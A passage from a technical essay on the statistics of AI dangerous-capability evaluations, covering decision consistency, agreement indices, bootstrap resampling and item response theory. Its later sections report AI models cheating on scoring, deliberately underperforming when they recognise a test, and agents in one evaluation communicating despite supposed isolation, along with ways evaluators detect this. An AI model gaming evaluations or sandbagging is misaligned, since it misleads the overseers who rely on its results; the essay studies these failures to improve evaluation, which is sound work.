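where *F*(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Two independent runs both land above the cutoff with probability *q*², and both land below it with probability (1 − *q*)². So

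decision consistency = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

*A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004) gives the same formula for one person taking an exam.

Suppose a model's true score is 0.77, the cutoff is 0.80 and the standard error is 0.05. The true score is then 0.6 standard errors below the cutoff, and about 27% of runs will land above it. An evaluator who ran the test twice would get the same verdict about 60% of the time (0.27² + 0.73²) and conflicting verdicts about 40% of the time.

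| Distance from true score to cutoff, in standard errors | One run gives the correct verdict | Two runs agree | Both runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No better than chance | 50% | – |
| 0.25 | 60% | 52% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 10% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 88% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | Under 0.001% |

The lowest possible agreement rate is 50%, the same as for two coin flips. For 90% agreement, the true score must be about 1.6 standard errors from the cutoff, and for 95%, about 1.95.

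### Starting from an observed score

The table requires the true score, which nobody knows. An evaluator who has observed 0.77 can put that number into the formula, but the true score might be 0.74 or 0.81. Brennan and Wan also point out that the practical question changes after the first result, because the evaluator already has a below-cutoff verdict and wants to know whether one more run would repeat it.

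If every true score seemed equally likely before the test, an observed score of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.05 leads to three different probabilities:

- The true score is below the cutoff with a probability of 73%.
- A second run would also land below the cutoff with a probability of 66%. This is lower because the second run has an error of its own, so the typical difference between two runs is √2 times the standard error.
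- Two new runs would agree with each other 60% of the time if the true score were exactly 0.77.

A report that gives a single figure for the stability of a verdict should therefore define that figure. The second figure is usually the most useful for a reader with one published score. It equals *F*(*d* / √2), where *d* is the distance from the observed score to the cutoff in standard errors. It is 76% at one standard error, 92% at two and 98% at three.

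Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on Anthropic's first virology task, where the cutoff was 0.80. If that score was an average of ten attempts with a standard error of about three points, as assumed earlier, another ten attempts would have only a 59% chance of averaging above the cutoff again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47% on 45 software problems, where the cutoff was 50%. Given the standard errors estimated earlier, a rerun on the same 45 problems would give the same verdict about 98% of the time, but a run on 45 new problems of the same kind would do so only about 64% of the time.

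### Agreement on the wrong verdict

Random error alone rarely makes two runs both give the wrong verdict unless the true score is close to the cutoff, but an error that both runs share easily can. Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and a model's true score, averaged over all suitable graders, is 0.83, but both runs use the same strict grader, who scores 0.06 lower than average. The runs' scores then center on 0.77. If the remaining random error has a standard deviation of 0.02, the two runs agree 88% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases both miss the capability. Adding test items reduces the random error but not the grader's error. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the runs agree 99.7% of the time, almost always on the wrong verdict.

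*The Internal and External Optimality of Decisions Based on Tests* (Mellenbergh and van der Linden, 1979) gives an extreme example. Only half the people taking a selection test are suitable, but the pass mark is so low that everyone passes. A second test would also pass everyone, so the decisions are perfectly consistent even though half of them are wrong. Consistency depends only on where the cutoff lies on the test, while correctness also depends on where the line between suitable and unsuitable people lies.

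A dangerous-capability evaluation can err in the opposite direction, as it does under the rule that requires success on all ten pathogens. A model with an independent 80% chance of success on each will reach that cutoff in only 11% of runs. Two runs will therefore give the same verdict 81% of the time, and that verdict will almost always be that the model is below the cutoff.

Mellenbergh and van der Linden concluded that testers should judge a decision procedure by its expected loss, meaning the harm from each kind of error weighted by its probability. Hambleton and Novick had already shown, in their 1972 paper *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, that the relative harm of the errors can change the verdict. If wrongly passing a student is eight times as harmful as wrongly holding one back, a student with an 85% chance of having mastered the material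 should still not pass. High decision consistency is necessary for trusting a verdict but not sufficient, because the measure counts every disagreement equally and ignores errors that both evaluations make.

### Estimates from groups of test-takers

Hambleton and Novick also proposed the basic index of agreement, which is the proportion of decisions that come out the same on two parallel tests. They objected to using correlations for tests with a pass mark because students who have just finished a unit often get very similar scores, which makes the correlation low even if every student would get the same pass or fail result both times.

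For the five invented models used earlier to compare reliability coefficients, scores on the two runs were perfectly correlated, but model C fell from above the 50% cutoff to below it. The runs gave the same verdict on four of the five models, so the agreement index is 80%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

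Three of the five models were above the cutoff on the first run and two on the second, and the verdicts matched for four of the five. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.62. Mellenbergh and van der Linden criticize kappa for this purpose, partly because it can reach 1 only if both runs put the same share of test-takers above the cutoff.

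Kappa is also useless for a single model. If each run of one model lands above the cutoff with probability *q*, the agreement expected by chance is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is the same as the actual expected agreement between two runs. Kappa is then zero even for a model three standard errors from the cutoff, which would get the same verdict almost every time.

Giving people the same test twice is difficult because they remember questions and improve with practice. In 1976, Subkoviak and Huynh each published a way to estimate agreement from one sitting. Brennan and Wan describe these methods, as do Mellenbergh and van der Linden. Subkoviak's method estimates each person's true proportion of correct answers and uses the binomial distribution to find *q*, the person's chance of reaching the cutoff. The chance of getting the same verdict twice is then *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is averaged over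 everyone. The same calculation works for a single model. If it answers 77 of 100 questions correctly and the cutoff is 80, the binomial distribution gives a 28% chance of reaching the cutoff and about 60% agreement, nearly the same as the bell curve gives.

The binomial step assumes a new random set of items with one trial each, so it doesn't predict the result of rerunning the same items. Items may also differ in difficulty, but *Effects of Item Difficulty Heterogeneity on the Estimation of True-Score* found, in both real and simulated data, that large differences affected Subkoviak's estimate no more than uniform difficulty did.

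Subkoviak also suggested moving each person's score toward the group average before using it, much as partial pooling does. This adjustment requires a group and can change verdicts. In an example from Hambleton and Novick, a student scores 0.7 before instruction, above the cutoff of 0.65, while the class averages 0.4. With a reliability of 0.5, the adjusted score is 0.55, below the cutoff. A developer who adjusted a new model's score toward the average of older, weaker models could miss a real capability in the same way.

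Huynh's method needs scores from a group of test-takers. It assumes that their true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that errors are binomial. Under these assumptions, the average and variance of the observed scores determine how often two tests would give the same verdict. For the five models, the scores from the first run imply a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2.

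| Method, with a cutoff of 50% | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Comparing the two runs | 80% |
| Subkoviak, using observed scores | 78% |
| Subkoviak, moving scores halfway to the average | 65% |
| Huynh | 71% |

The last three estimates use only the first run, so they cannot reflect the timeouts that lowered every score on the second run. They differ from one another because they make different assumptions about the true scores, and five models are far too few to test those assumptions. *Statistical Inference for two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing* (Huynh, 1979) provides standard errors for the estimates and minimum numbers of test-takers. *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test* (Wilcox) uses real data to show that the beta-binomial model can produce impossible parameter values, and that it can fit badly, which can seriously distort the estimate.

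Subkoviak's and Huynh's methods require items scored as right or wrong. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) extends the approach to scores with partial credit or weighted parts. Its method uses the reliability coefficient to find the test's effective length, which is the number of right-or-wrong items that would give equally precise scores. It then fits a four-parameter beta distribution to the true scores and estimates consistency and accuracy. In the paper's checks, the estimates were mostly within one percentage point of the actual values.

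Like the reliability coefficient, Livingston and Lewis's method needs scores from many test-takers. For a single model, an evaluator can calculate a similar effective length by dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by the squared standard error, where *p* is the model's score. A score of 0.77 with a standard error of 0.05 gives an effective length of about 71 items, however complicated the scoring was.

### An index that includes the cutoff

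Brennan and Kane's dependability index for a cutoff, from 1977, measures something different from agreement between verdicts. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

Φ(*c*) = ( σ_m² + ( *μ* − *c* )² ) / ( σ_m² + ( *μ* − *c* )² + σ_Δ² )

*μ* is the group's average true score, σ_m² is the variance of the true scores, and σ_Δ² is the full error variance, including variance from item difficulty and grader leniency. The formula is the ordinary absolute coefficient, Φ, with two (*μ* − *c*)² terms added. These terms make the index rise as the group's average moves away from the cutoff, because an error of a given size is then less likely to move a typical member of the group across the cutoff.

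A new frontier model may not be typical of the group of models used to compute the index. In the earlier example with 50 items and one grader, the true scores had a variance of 70 and the full error variance was 60. If the models average 60% and the cutoff is 80%, the index is 470 / 530, or 0.89. But for a model in that group with a true score of 77%, two runs would agree only about 55% of the time. The index is high because most of the models are far from the cutoff.

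For a single model, σ_m² is zero, *μ* is the model's own true score, and the index becomes *d*² / (1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance from the true score to the cutoff in standard errors, so the index adds no information beyond *d*. It also gives heavy weight to large distances from the cutoff. Hambleton and Novick objected to this weighting in an earlier coefficient by Livingston, because the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff a score is on.

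| Method | Data needed | Usable for one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hambleton and Novick's agreement index | At least two runs | Yes, with many runs of that model |
| Subkoviak | One run with right-or-wrong items | Yes, unless it adjusts scores toward a group average |
| Huynh | One run by a group, with right-or-wrong items | No |
| Livingston and Lewis | One run by a group, and a reliability coefficient | No |
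| Brennan and Kane's index | Variance components from a group | Only as another way to state the distance from the cutoff |

AI evaluators can often avoid the single-sitting estimates. Brennan and Wan acknowledge that their own method would be unnecessary if everyone could take two forms of a test. Models don't usually remember earlier trials, so a developer can run an evaluation 20 times and count how often the verdicts agree. If *a* runs land above the cutoff and *b* below, the share of agreeing pairs is

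( *a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1) ) / ( ( *a* + *b* )( *a* + *b* − 1 ) )

If 15 runs score above the cutoff and 5 score below it, two different runs picked at random have a 230 / 380, or 61%, chance of giving the same verdict. If every run uses the same items, this figure applies only to those items.

### Resampling the verdict

A reader who has the result of every trial on every item can estimate how stable a verdict is without running the model again. Brennan and Wan use the bootstrap, a method that imitates new data by drawing repeatedly from the data in hand. Adapted to one model and the domain target, it has four steps:

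1. From the *N* items in the evaluation, draw *N* at random with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. Keep each item's trials together.
2. Calculate the score with the original scoring rule and compare it with the cutoff.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the share of resamples on each side of the cutoff.

For the fixed-set target, keep every item exactly once and draw each item's trials with replacement instead.

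In the opening example, with five items and three trials each, the model scored 60% against a cutoff of 50%. Two of its three columns were above the cutoff and one was below, so only one of the three possible pairs of columns agreed. Resampling the items puts 77% of the resamples above the cutoff and 23% below. Resampling trials within the five items puts 86% above. The formula for two runs gives agreement of 65% when items are resampled and 75% when trials are.

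These figures are somewhat optimistic. Brennan and Wan warn that resamples resemble the original data more than a new test would, so the method may overstate consistency. With five items, the resampled standard error is about 11% too small. A bell curve with the correct standard errors would put 73% and 81% of runs above the cutoff.

Drawing both items and trials at random for the domain target counts the random variation between trials twice, because the item averages already include it. The effect is usually small. With five trials per item and the variances used in the earlier examples, it makes the variance estimate 5% too large.

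Drawing trials for the fixed-set target has the opposite problem of understating the variance. With two trials per item, the resampled variance is half what it should be, and with one, the score never changes, so the evaluation would look perfectly consistent. If the score is an average, drawing *R* − 1 trials per item instead of *R* corrects the variance, but this requires at least two trials per item.

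The resampling should follow the way the evaluators built the test. If the test has ten questions on each pathogen, the reader should draw pathogens at random and keep each one's ten questions together. If the score combines multiple-choice questions with a few long tasks at fixed weights, the reader should draw from each kind separately, as Brennan and Wan do for exams with several parts. But dividing the test into too many categories hides the variation, because if every long task is its own category, each resample will contain the same long tasks.

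The choice of method moderately changes the estimated agreement. Brennan and Wan applied the bootstrap to a licensing exam with 80 multiple-choice and eight longer questions, taken by 129 people. The average agreement between two runs ranged from 0.907 to 0.921, depending on how they grouped the questions and whether they adjusted the resamples for difficulty. An older method, which splits the test in half and projects the result to full length, gave 0.865.

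Resampling can't show how much a verdict might vary when the data contain no successes. If a model fails all 20 trials of a task and a single success would put it above the cutoff, every resample will also contain 20 failures, so the verdict will look perfectly stable. An exact binomial limit is appropriate in that case. Resampling has a similar weakness when a rule uses the model's best attempt, because no resample can contain a better attempt than the best one observed.

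### Errors that resampling cannot detect

If the evaluator used one prompt, one grader and one version of the test software, every resample will use them too. Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 items, the cutoff is 56%, and equally suitable graders differ by about four points. Resampling the items would give a 99% chance that two runs reach the same verdict. If each run used a different grader, the chance would be about 71%. Weak elicitation and mistakes in the answer key are also the same in every resample.

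*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rated how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available AI agents for reliability and safety. Language models judged 40 features of each agent, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level from 0 to 7, or "undetermined" if the judges had not seen enough evidence. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed.

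These are agreement indices of the kind Hambleton and Novick proposed, although the study concerns engineering quality rather than dangerous capabilities. The samples are small, with exact 95% intervals of 73% to 98% for the repeated judgments and 28% to 72% for the changed evidence. Because 29 of the 30 agents were either at level 1 or undetermined, two sets of judgments made at random in the same proportions would have matched about 48% of the time. The 90% agreement on the same evidence is therefore well above chance, but the 50% agreement on changed evidence may not be.

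A resampled verdict is most useful if the report also lists what varied. For the five-item example, a developer could write that 77% of resamples were above the cutoff when the items varied and the prompt, grader and software stayed the same. An evaluator who used several graders or prompts can resample those too, but two or three graders give only a rough idea of how much others would differ. A second run with new items and a new grader is a better test, and even one can reveal a large error that thousands of resamples would miss.

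## Whether the formulas' assumptions hold for frontier models

Most reliability formulas come from exams given to large groups of people, with questions drawn from large banks of similar questions. A dangerous-capability evaluation may have a few dozen hand-built tasks and one new model. To calculate a standard error for that model, evaluators assume that they drew the tasks at random, that errors on different tasks are unrelated, and that the true score stays the same. For reliability coefficients and the Spearman–Brown formula, they also need a suitable group of models. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and most violations make a score look more trustworthy than it is.

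### Random or comparable items

To draw items at random, an evaluator needs a list of everything in the domain, or a rule for generating it. Nobody has such a list of the ways a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Designers instead write tasks based on threat models, which are accounts of how someone could cause harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorist attempts and on what new technology makes possible, and choosing tasks that cover diverse capabilities. This is a sensible way to choose items, but it doesn't produce a random sample.

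Public benchmarks have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their LeetCode problems are a complete set from one period rather than a sample, so they call it an idealization to treat the differences between problems as sampling error.

The items in a dangerous-capability suite also differ in kind. The biology tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cover both knowledge and experimental design, and Meta says they do not cover every capability that could help someone in practice.

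Suppose a test has 50 knowledge questions, of which a model gets 90% right, and 50 design tasks, of which it gets 30% right. Its score is 60%, and the binomial formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points. If every version of the test would have the same mix, that is too large, and the correct figure is 3.9 points:

√( 0.5² × 0.09 / 50 + 0.5² × 0.21 / 50 ) = 0.039

But the designers chose the mix of questions and tasks. With 70 knowledge questions and 30 design tasks, the expected score would be 72%, and with the numbers reversed it would be 48%. Whether the expected score exceeded a 55% cutoff would therefore depend on the designers' choice, which neither standard error reflects.

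Evaluators can fix this by writing a blueprint before testing that lists each kind of item and its weight, as Stanford AIMS Lab recommends. They can then report a score for each kind. In the example, readers would see that the model knows a lot of biology but designs experiments badly, which they can't tell from the 60% score.

An item may also test different abilities in different models, for example biological skill in one and pattern-matching in another. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a model can do well on some tests that use genetic sequences by relying on simple statistics, such as sequence length or how often each chemical letter appears. Evaluators can check for this by removing these shortcuts and seeing whether the score falls sharply.

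### One ability or several

A mixed test would be easier to interpret if a single ability determined how well models did on every kind of item. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis, which finds a few underlying factors that could explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Studies differ on how many factors explain models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributed 90% of the variance in five benchmarks to a single component, but reported a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settled on four dimensions, and *From Benchmarks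 to Skills* (2025) also found several distinct skills. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analyzed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and preferred a structure with one strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark.

The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large set of results seemed to stand in for model size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly says that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. A strong general factor across models of many sizes and release years is therefore weak evidence that this year's frontier models differ in only one way.

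Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one component that explained about half the variance in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on the second component, and these models were relatively good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence that models improve at many things together because developers work on many things, rather than because one ability underlies them all. If so, a developer could greatly improve one dangerous skill without changing the others much.

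Models that do better on one safety test can do worse on another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight benchmarks of how safely models behave. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful. These benchmarks measure behavior rather than dangerous abilities, so a biology or hacking suite may well have a different number of factors.

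The standard error of one model's score doesn't depend on how many abilities the items test, as long as the evaluator samples the items fairly. The Spearman–Brown formula is more sensitive to the number of abilities. In Ellis's simulations with two unrelated skills, it tended to overpredict reliability from short tests, but this tendency faded over the first 20 to 30 items. A ten-item pilot that mixes several skills is therefore a poor basis for predicting the reliability of a 100-item test. A longer pilot, or a separate prediction for each kind of item, would be better.

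### Independent errors

Independence means that, once we account for a model's ability, its result on one item does not help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that starting each item with no memory of the last does not guarantee independence. Two items may depend on the same fact or the same faulty tool, and then a model tends to get both right or both wrong.

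Hardy and colleagues found such links in practice. Some pairs of items remained correlated under every structure they tried, including those with a general factor and a factor for each benchmark.

Shared errors make the usual standard error too small, which clustering can correct. They also raise Cronbach's alpha. For example, a 20-item test might have an alpha of 0.60. Adding a reworded copy of each item, which every model answers exactly as it answered the original, raises alpha to 0.81, although the copies provide no new information. This is higher than the 0.75 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for adding 20 new items.

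The formulas also assume that reruns are independent. Stored responses break this assumption, as they did in Anand's study of graders. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider might change how it runs the model partway through. Evaluators can turn off response storage where possible and spread reruns over several days.

Agents that run at the same time may also help one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in one OpenAI evaluation had communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated, and some with the same task worked together. If contact on that scale created a correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of results, the design effect would be 1 + 1,199 × 0.01, or about 13. The 1,200 attempts would give about as much information as 92 independent ones.

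Contact of this kind also means that the average score no longer shows what one agent can do alone. Joint ability matters too, because an attacker might run many cooperating agents. Measuring it requires repeating the whole group's attempt. When an evaluation is meant to measure one agent's ability, designers should keep each agent's files, networks and software downloads separate, and search the records for signs of contact. If agents did cooperate, the evaluator should count the connected group as one trial or run the test again.

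Memorized items also inflate scores. Suppose a model would solve 45% of unfamiliar items but has memorized the answers to ten of the 100 in the test. Its expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45, or 50.5%, which is above a cutoff of 50%. This score overestimates the model's performance in the wider domain, and rerunning the test repeats the error.

Item-fit statistics can help find memorized items. The evaluator estimates each model's probability *P* of solving an item from its results on the rest of the test, then calculates

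*z*² = ( result − *P* )² / ( *P* × ( 1 − *P* ) )

where the result is 1 or 0. The average of *z*² over all models should be about 1, and Stanford AIMS Lab treats values above 2 as serious misfit. If a weak model had a 5% chance of solving an item and solved it anyway, *z*² is 19. Among 40 models, three such surprises would raise the average to about 2.4 if the others still averaged 1. But if every model has memorized the item, it will simply look easy, so new or private items are a better safeguard.

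In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR recommends that evaluators get specific evidence of memorization, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, before excluding a task on which a model did well. This rule is sensible for dangerous capabilities because discarding successes on suspicion alone could hide a real ability.

### A population of test-takers

Evaluators use reliability coefficients and item-difficulty estimates as if they had tested many independent members of a relevant population. But there are few frontier models, and many other models are closely related. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that querying one model repeatedly can reduce noise in its results but doesn't add test-takers. Estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can therefore be much less precise than those from large human samples.

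Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable such estimates can be for discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates weaker models from stronger ones. They split their models into two halves at random, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination from the other half. The items retained only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so much of it was due to chance, even with up to 192 models. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values raised the shares retained to 68% and 76%.

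Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on their leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and gives the largest model families too much influence.

The median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73, and Epoch requires at least five shared models for each pair. A correlation of 0.73 would have these approximate 95% intervals:

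| Models behind the estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 unrelated models | −0.43 to 0.98 |
| 50 unrelated models | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| 50 models from 10 families, with near-identical models in each | 0.19 to 0.93 |

The last row treats each family as one observation. Models in a family are not identical, so the right interval would be somewhere between those in the last two rows. An evaluator can find it by resampling whole families instead of single models.

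Closely related models can also lower a reliability coefficient, because their true scores hardly differ. The safest way to judge a single model is still to use its own standard error.

### Equal precision at every level

A single reliability coefficient or average standard error suggests that a test is equally precise for all models. In fact, a test says most about models that find its items neither very easy nor very hard. Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, describes this with a curve for each item:

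*P* = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−*a* × ( θ − *b* )) )

*P* is the chance that a model with ability θ solves an item, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Test information is the sum over items of *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. *P* × (1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is 50% and nearly zero when a model almost always or almost never solves the item.

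The table below is for 100 items of equal difficulty with *a* = 1. Stanford AIMS Lab also calculates conditional reliability, the reliability at one level of ability, as 1 − 1 / (information × variance of ability). The variance of ability is 1 here.

| Share of items solved | Information | Standard error of ability | Conditional reliability | Items needed to match 100 at the 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
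| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 100 |
| 80% or 20% | 16 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 156 |
| 95% or 5% | 4.75 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 526 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.99 | 1.01 | About 0 | 2,525 |

In percentage points, the standard error instead falls, from 5.0 at a score of 50% to 1.0 at a score of 99%. A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, can therefore look very precise. But the same difference in ability also produces a smaller difference in scores near the maximum. A model one unit of ability weaker than one that scores 50% would be expected to score 27%, which is more than four standard errors lower. If the stronger model scored 99%, the weaker one would be expected to score 97.3%, which is less than two standard errors lower.

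The reliability of a verdict depends on how much information the items provide at the level of ability the cutoff is supposed to represent. If the items are far too easy, models well below the capability threshold will score above almost any cutoff, which produces false alarms. If the items are far too hard, even a model above the threshold may solve none of them, and the evaluation will miss the capability. Reruns help little in either case, because each one adds so little information.

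Designers should therefore choose items that a model right at the capability threshold would solve about half the time. Such a model may not exist yet, so they have to estimate the difficulty from human performance or from weaker models, and include a range of difficulties in case the estimate is wrong. A wrong estimate loses more information when items have high discrimination. An item with *a* = 2 gives four times as much information as one with *a* = 1 when ability equals difficulty, but only about two-thirds as much when they are two units apart. According to Epoch AI, whole benchmarks involve the same tradeoff, because those on which scores rise steeply with general capability saturate quickly, while those with a gentler slope can separate a wider range of models.

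An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such items could recover a model's score on several complete benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. However, adaptive selection doesn't make the original benchmark a better sample of the domain, so the ten items cannot support a stronger claim about danger than the full benchmark would.

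### A true score that stays the same

A true score is specific to one version of the model with a given set of tools, reasoning limit and amount of elicitation. If any of these changes, the true score may change too, and the old standard error no longer applies.

A better software harness can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. If the set had contained 100 flaws, the standard error of the first score would have been about two points, which would not have indicated how much a better harness could raise the score.

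Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on ability, because nobody can show that elicitation was as good as possible. That is right about a model's full potential, but a developer worried about misuse can make a narrower claim about the ability people can draw out, which Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge is what matters for misuse. If evaluators have better tools and more access than the attackers they are worried about, a low score is meaningful evidence about what those attackers can do with the model. It is weaker evidence about a hostile government, and it weakens further as elicitation methods improve.

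Settings can also change in the middle of a test. For the two models that Zhou and colleagues left out of their medians, the output-length limit differed between the two halves of the benchmark. An average over both halves mixes two true scores, and part of the apparent difference between items may come from the change in limit.

A provider may also replace the model behind an online service without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest either retesting the service with 40 items and comparing the result with the model's past ability, or comparing the service's answers with a stored set from the original model. A 40-item test can reveal only a large change, because a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 15 points. Comparing answers item by item can detect a substitute even if its overall ability is similar. Evaluators should record the exact version and settings,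 and start a new evaluation if either changes.

To handle weak elicitation, METR recommends that evaluators improve the setup on separate development tasks, run the real test, and then sort the remaining failures. "Spurious" failures have an easy, general fix, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, should still count as failures. METR calls its advice informed guesswork and had not tested the whole procedure, but the distinction is useful because the variance formulas count both kinds of failure the same way.

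METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of a task with a ten-point scale. The usual calculation gives an average of 3.3 and a standard error of 1.7. METR regards such large variation as a warning sign, since the agent may sometimes crash or misread an ambiguous instruction. If a bug caused the four low scores, the other two runs average 8.5, which would put the agent above a cutoff of 5 instead of below it. A lucky guess could equally explain the two high scores, so someone has to read the records of the runs to find the cause.

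### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which raises its score and can cause a false alarm. It may also perform worse than it could, perhaps because it recognizes that it is being tested, and this can hide a capability. Either can happen on every run, so averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the error.

The total error combines the standard error and the bias:

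typical total error = √( standard error² + bias² )

If the standard error is four points and the bias is ten, the total error is 10.8 points. Four times as many items would halve the standard error but reduce the total error only to 10.2 points. Error from weak elicitation adds to the total in the same way as this bias, so an evaluator who has a reasonable number of items will often gain more by looking for biases than by adding items.

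Evaluators can examine how a model reached its answers. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances that the results were not misleading. Both checks depend on trust, the first in the model's written reasoning and the second in the developer.

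The pattern of a model's results can provide other evidence. A model that gets easy items wrong and hard ones right is behaving oddly, even if its total score looks normal. To test statistics that detect such patterns, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave differently on some items of a safety benchmark. The statistics caught at least 80% of these cases while flagging 10% of ordinary models.

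Those rates are good enough to justify a closer look at a flagged model, but not to conclude that it underperformed selectively. If 2% of models did so, only about one in seven flagged models would be among them. The statistics also miss a model that underperforms equally on every item, because its results look like those of a weaker model. Detecting that requires a record of earlier performance, which a new model lacks. A model that underperformed without being instructed to might also produce different patterns in its results.

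Evaluators can check their procedure by testing it on a model trained to conceal a skill. If the procedure fails to reveal the skill, a below-cutoff result on a new model deserves less confidence.

### Using the formulas for planning

The formulas are still useful despite these problems, because an evaluator has to decide how many items to write and how many trials to run. Without a calculation, the evaluator will choose those numbers by habit or budget. A rough calculation is usually enough to show that a ten-item test cannot support a claim about a whole domain, or that a fifth rerun would add too little to be worth doing.

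Moderate errors in the inputs often make little difference. Zhou and colleagues misjudged the intraclass correlation by only about 0.1 on average in their pilots with two or three runs. If the true value is 0.75 and each item gets five trials, an error of 0.1 changes the design effect from 4 to 3.6 or 4.4, and the estimated standard error by only about 5%. Unrecognized dependence between items is a bigger risk. If it raises the variance by half, the earlier plan would need about 224 items instead of 149.

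A pilot can reveal some of these failures. For example, an evaluator could compare the model's scores on items by two writers. With 50 items each and an overall score of 60%, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about ten points from chance alone. Scores of 75% and 45% would be three standard errors apart, which strongly suggests that the writers produced different kinds of items. The evaluator should then treat writers as a source of variation, or fix how many items come from each. The pilot can't reveal a bias that affects every item equally.

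| Use of the formulas | Conditions for relying on it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the number of trials for a claim about the chosen items | The trials are isolated and the setup doesn't change |
| Choosing the number of items for a claim about a domain | The evaluator follows a blueprint and treats the answer as a minimum |
| Choosing between new items and reruns | A pilot has at least two trials per item |
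| Predicting the benefit of more ratings | The new raters come from the same pool as the old ones |
| Predicting the reliability of a longer test | The pilot has about 30 items or more, and the models resemble those of interest |
| Citing a group's reliability coefficient to support a verdict on one model | None, because the model's own standard error is the right measure |

A developer who plans a biology test using a variance component from a public coding benchmark is guessing. Even a small pilot with the actual model, items and tools would give a better estimate.

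## What to do when a score falls near the cutoff

Suppose a model scores 0.81 on an evaluation with a cutoff of 0.80, and the standard error is 0.05. (Claude Mythos 5.1 got this score on one of Anthropic's virology tasks, but the standard error is invented.) If every true score seemed equally likely before the test, there is a 42% chance that the true score is below the cutoff. The evaluator could report the verdict anyway, build in a safety margin or run more trials. Any of these can be reasonable, but the evaluator should choose before seeing the score. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends agreeing on thresholds in the design phase, because people who already know the score may argue for whichever rule gives the answer they want.

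### Score, interval and safety margin

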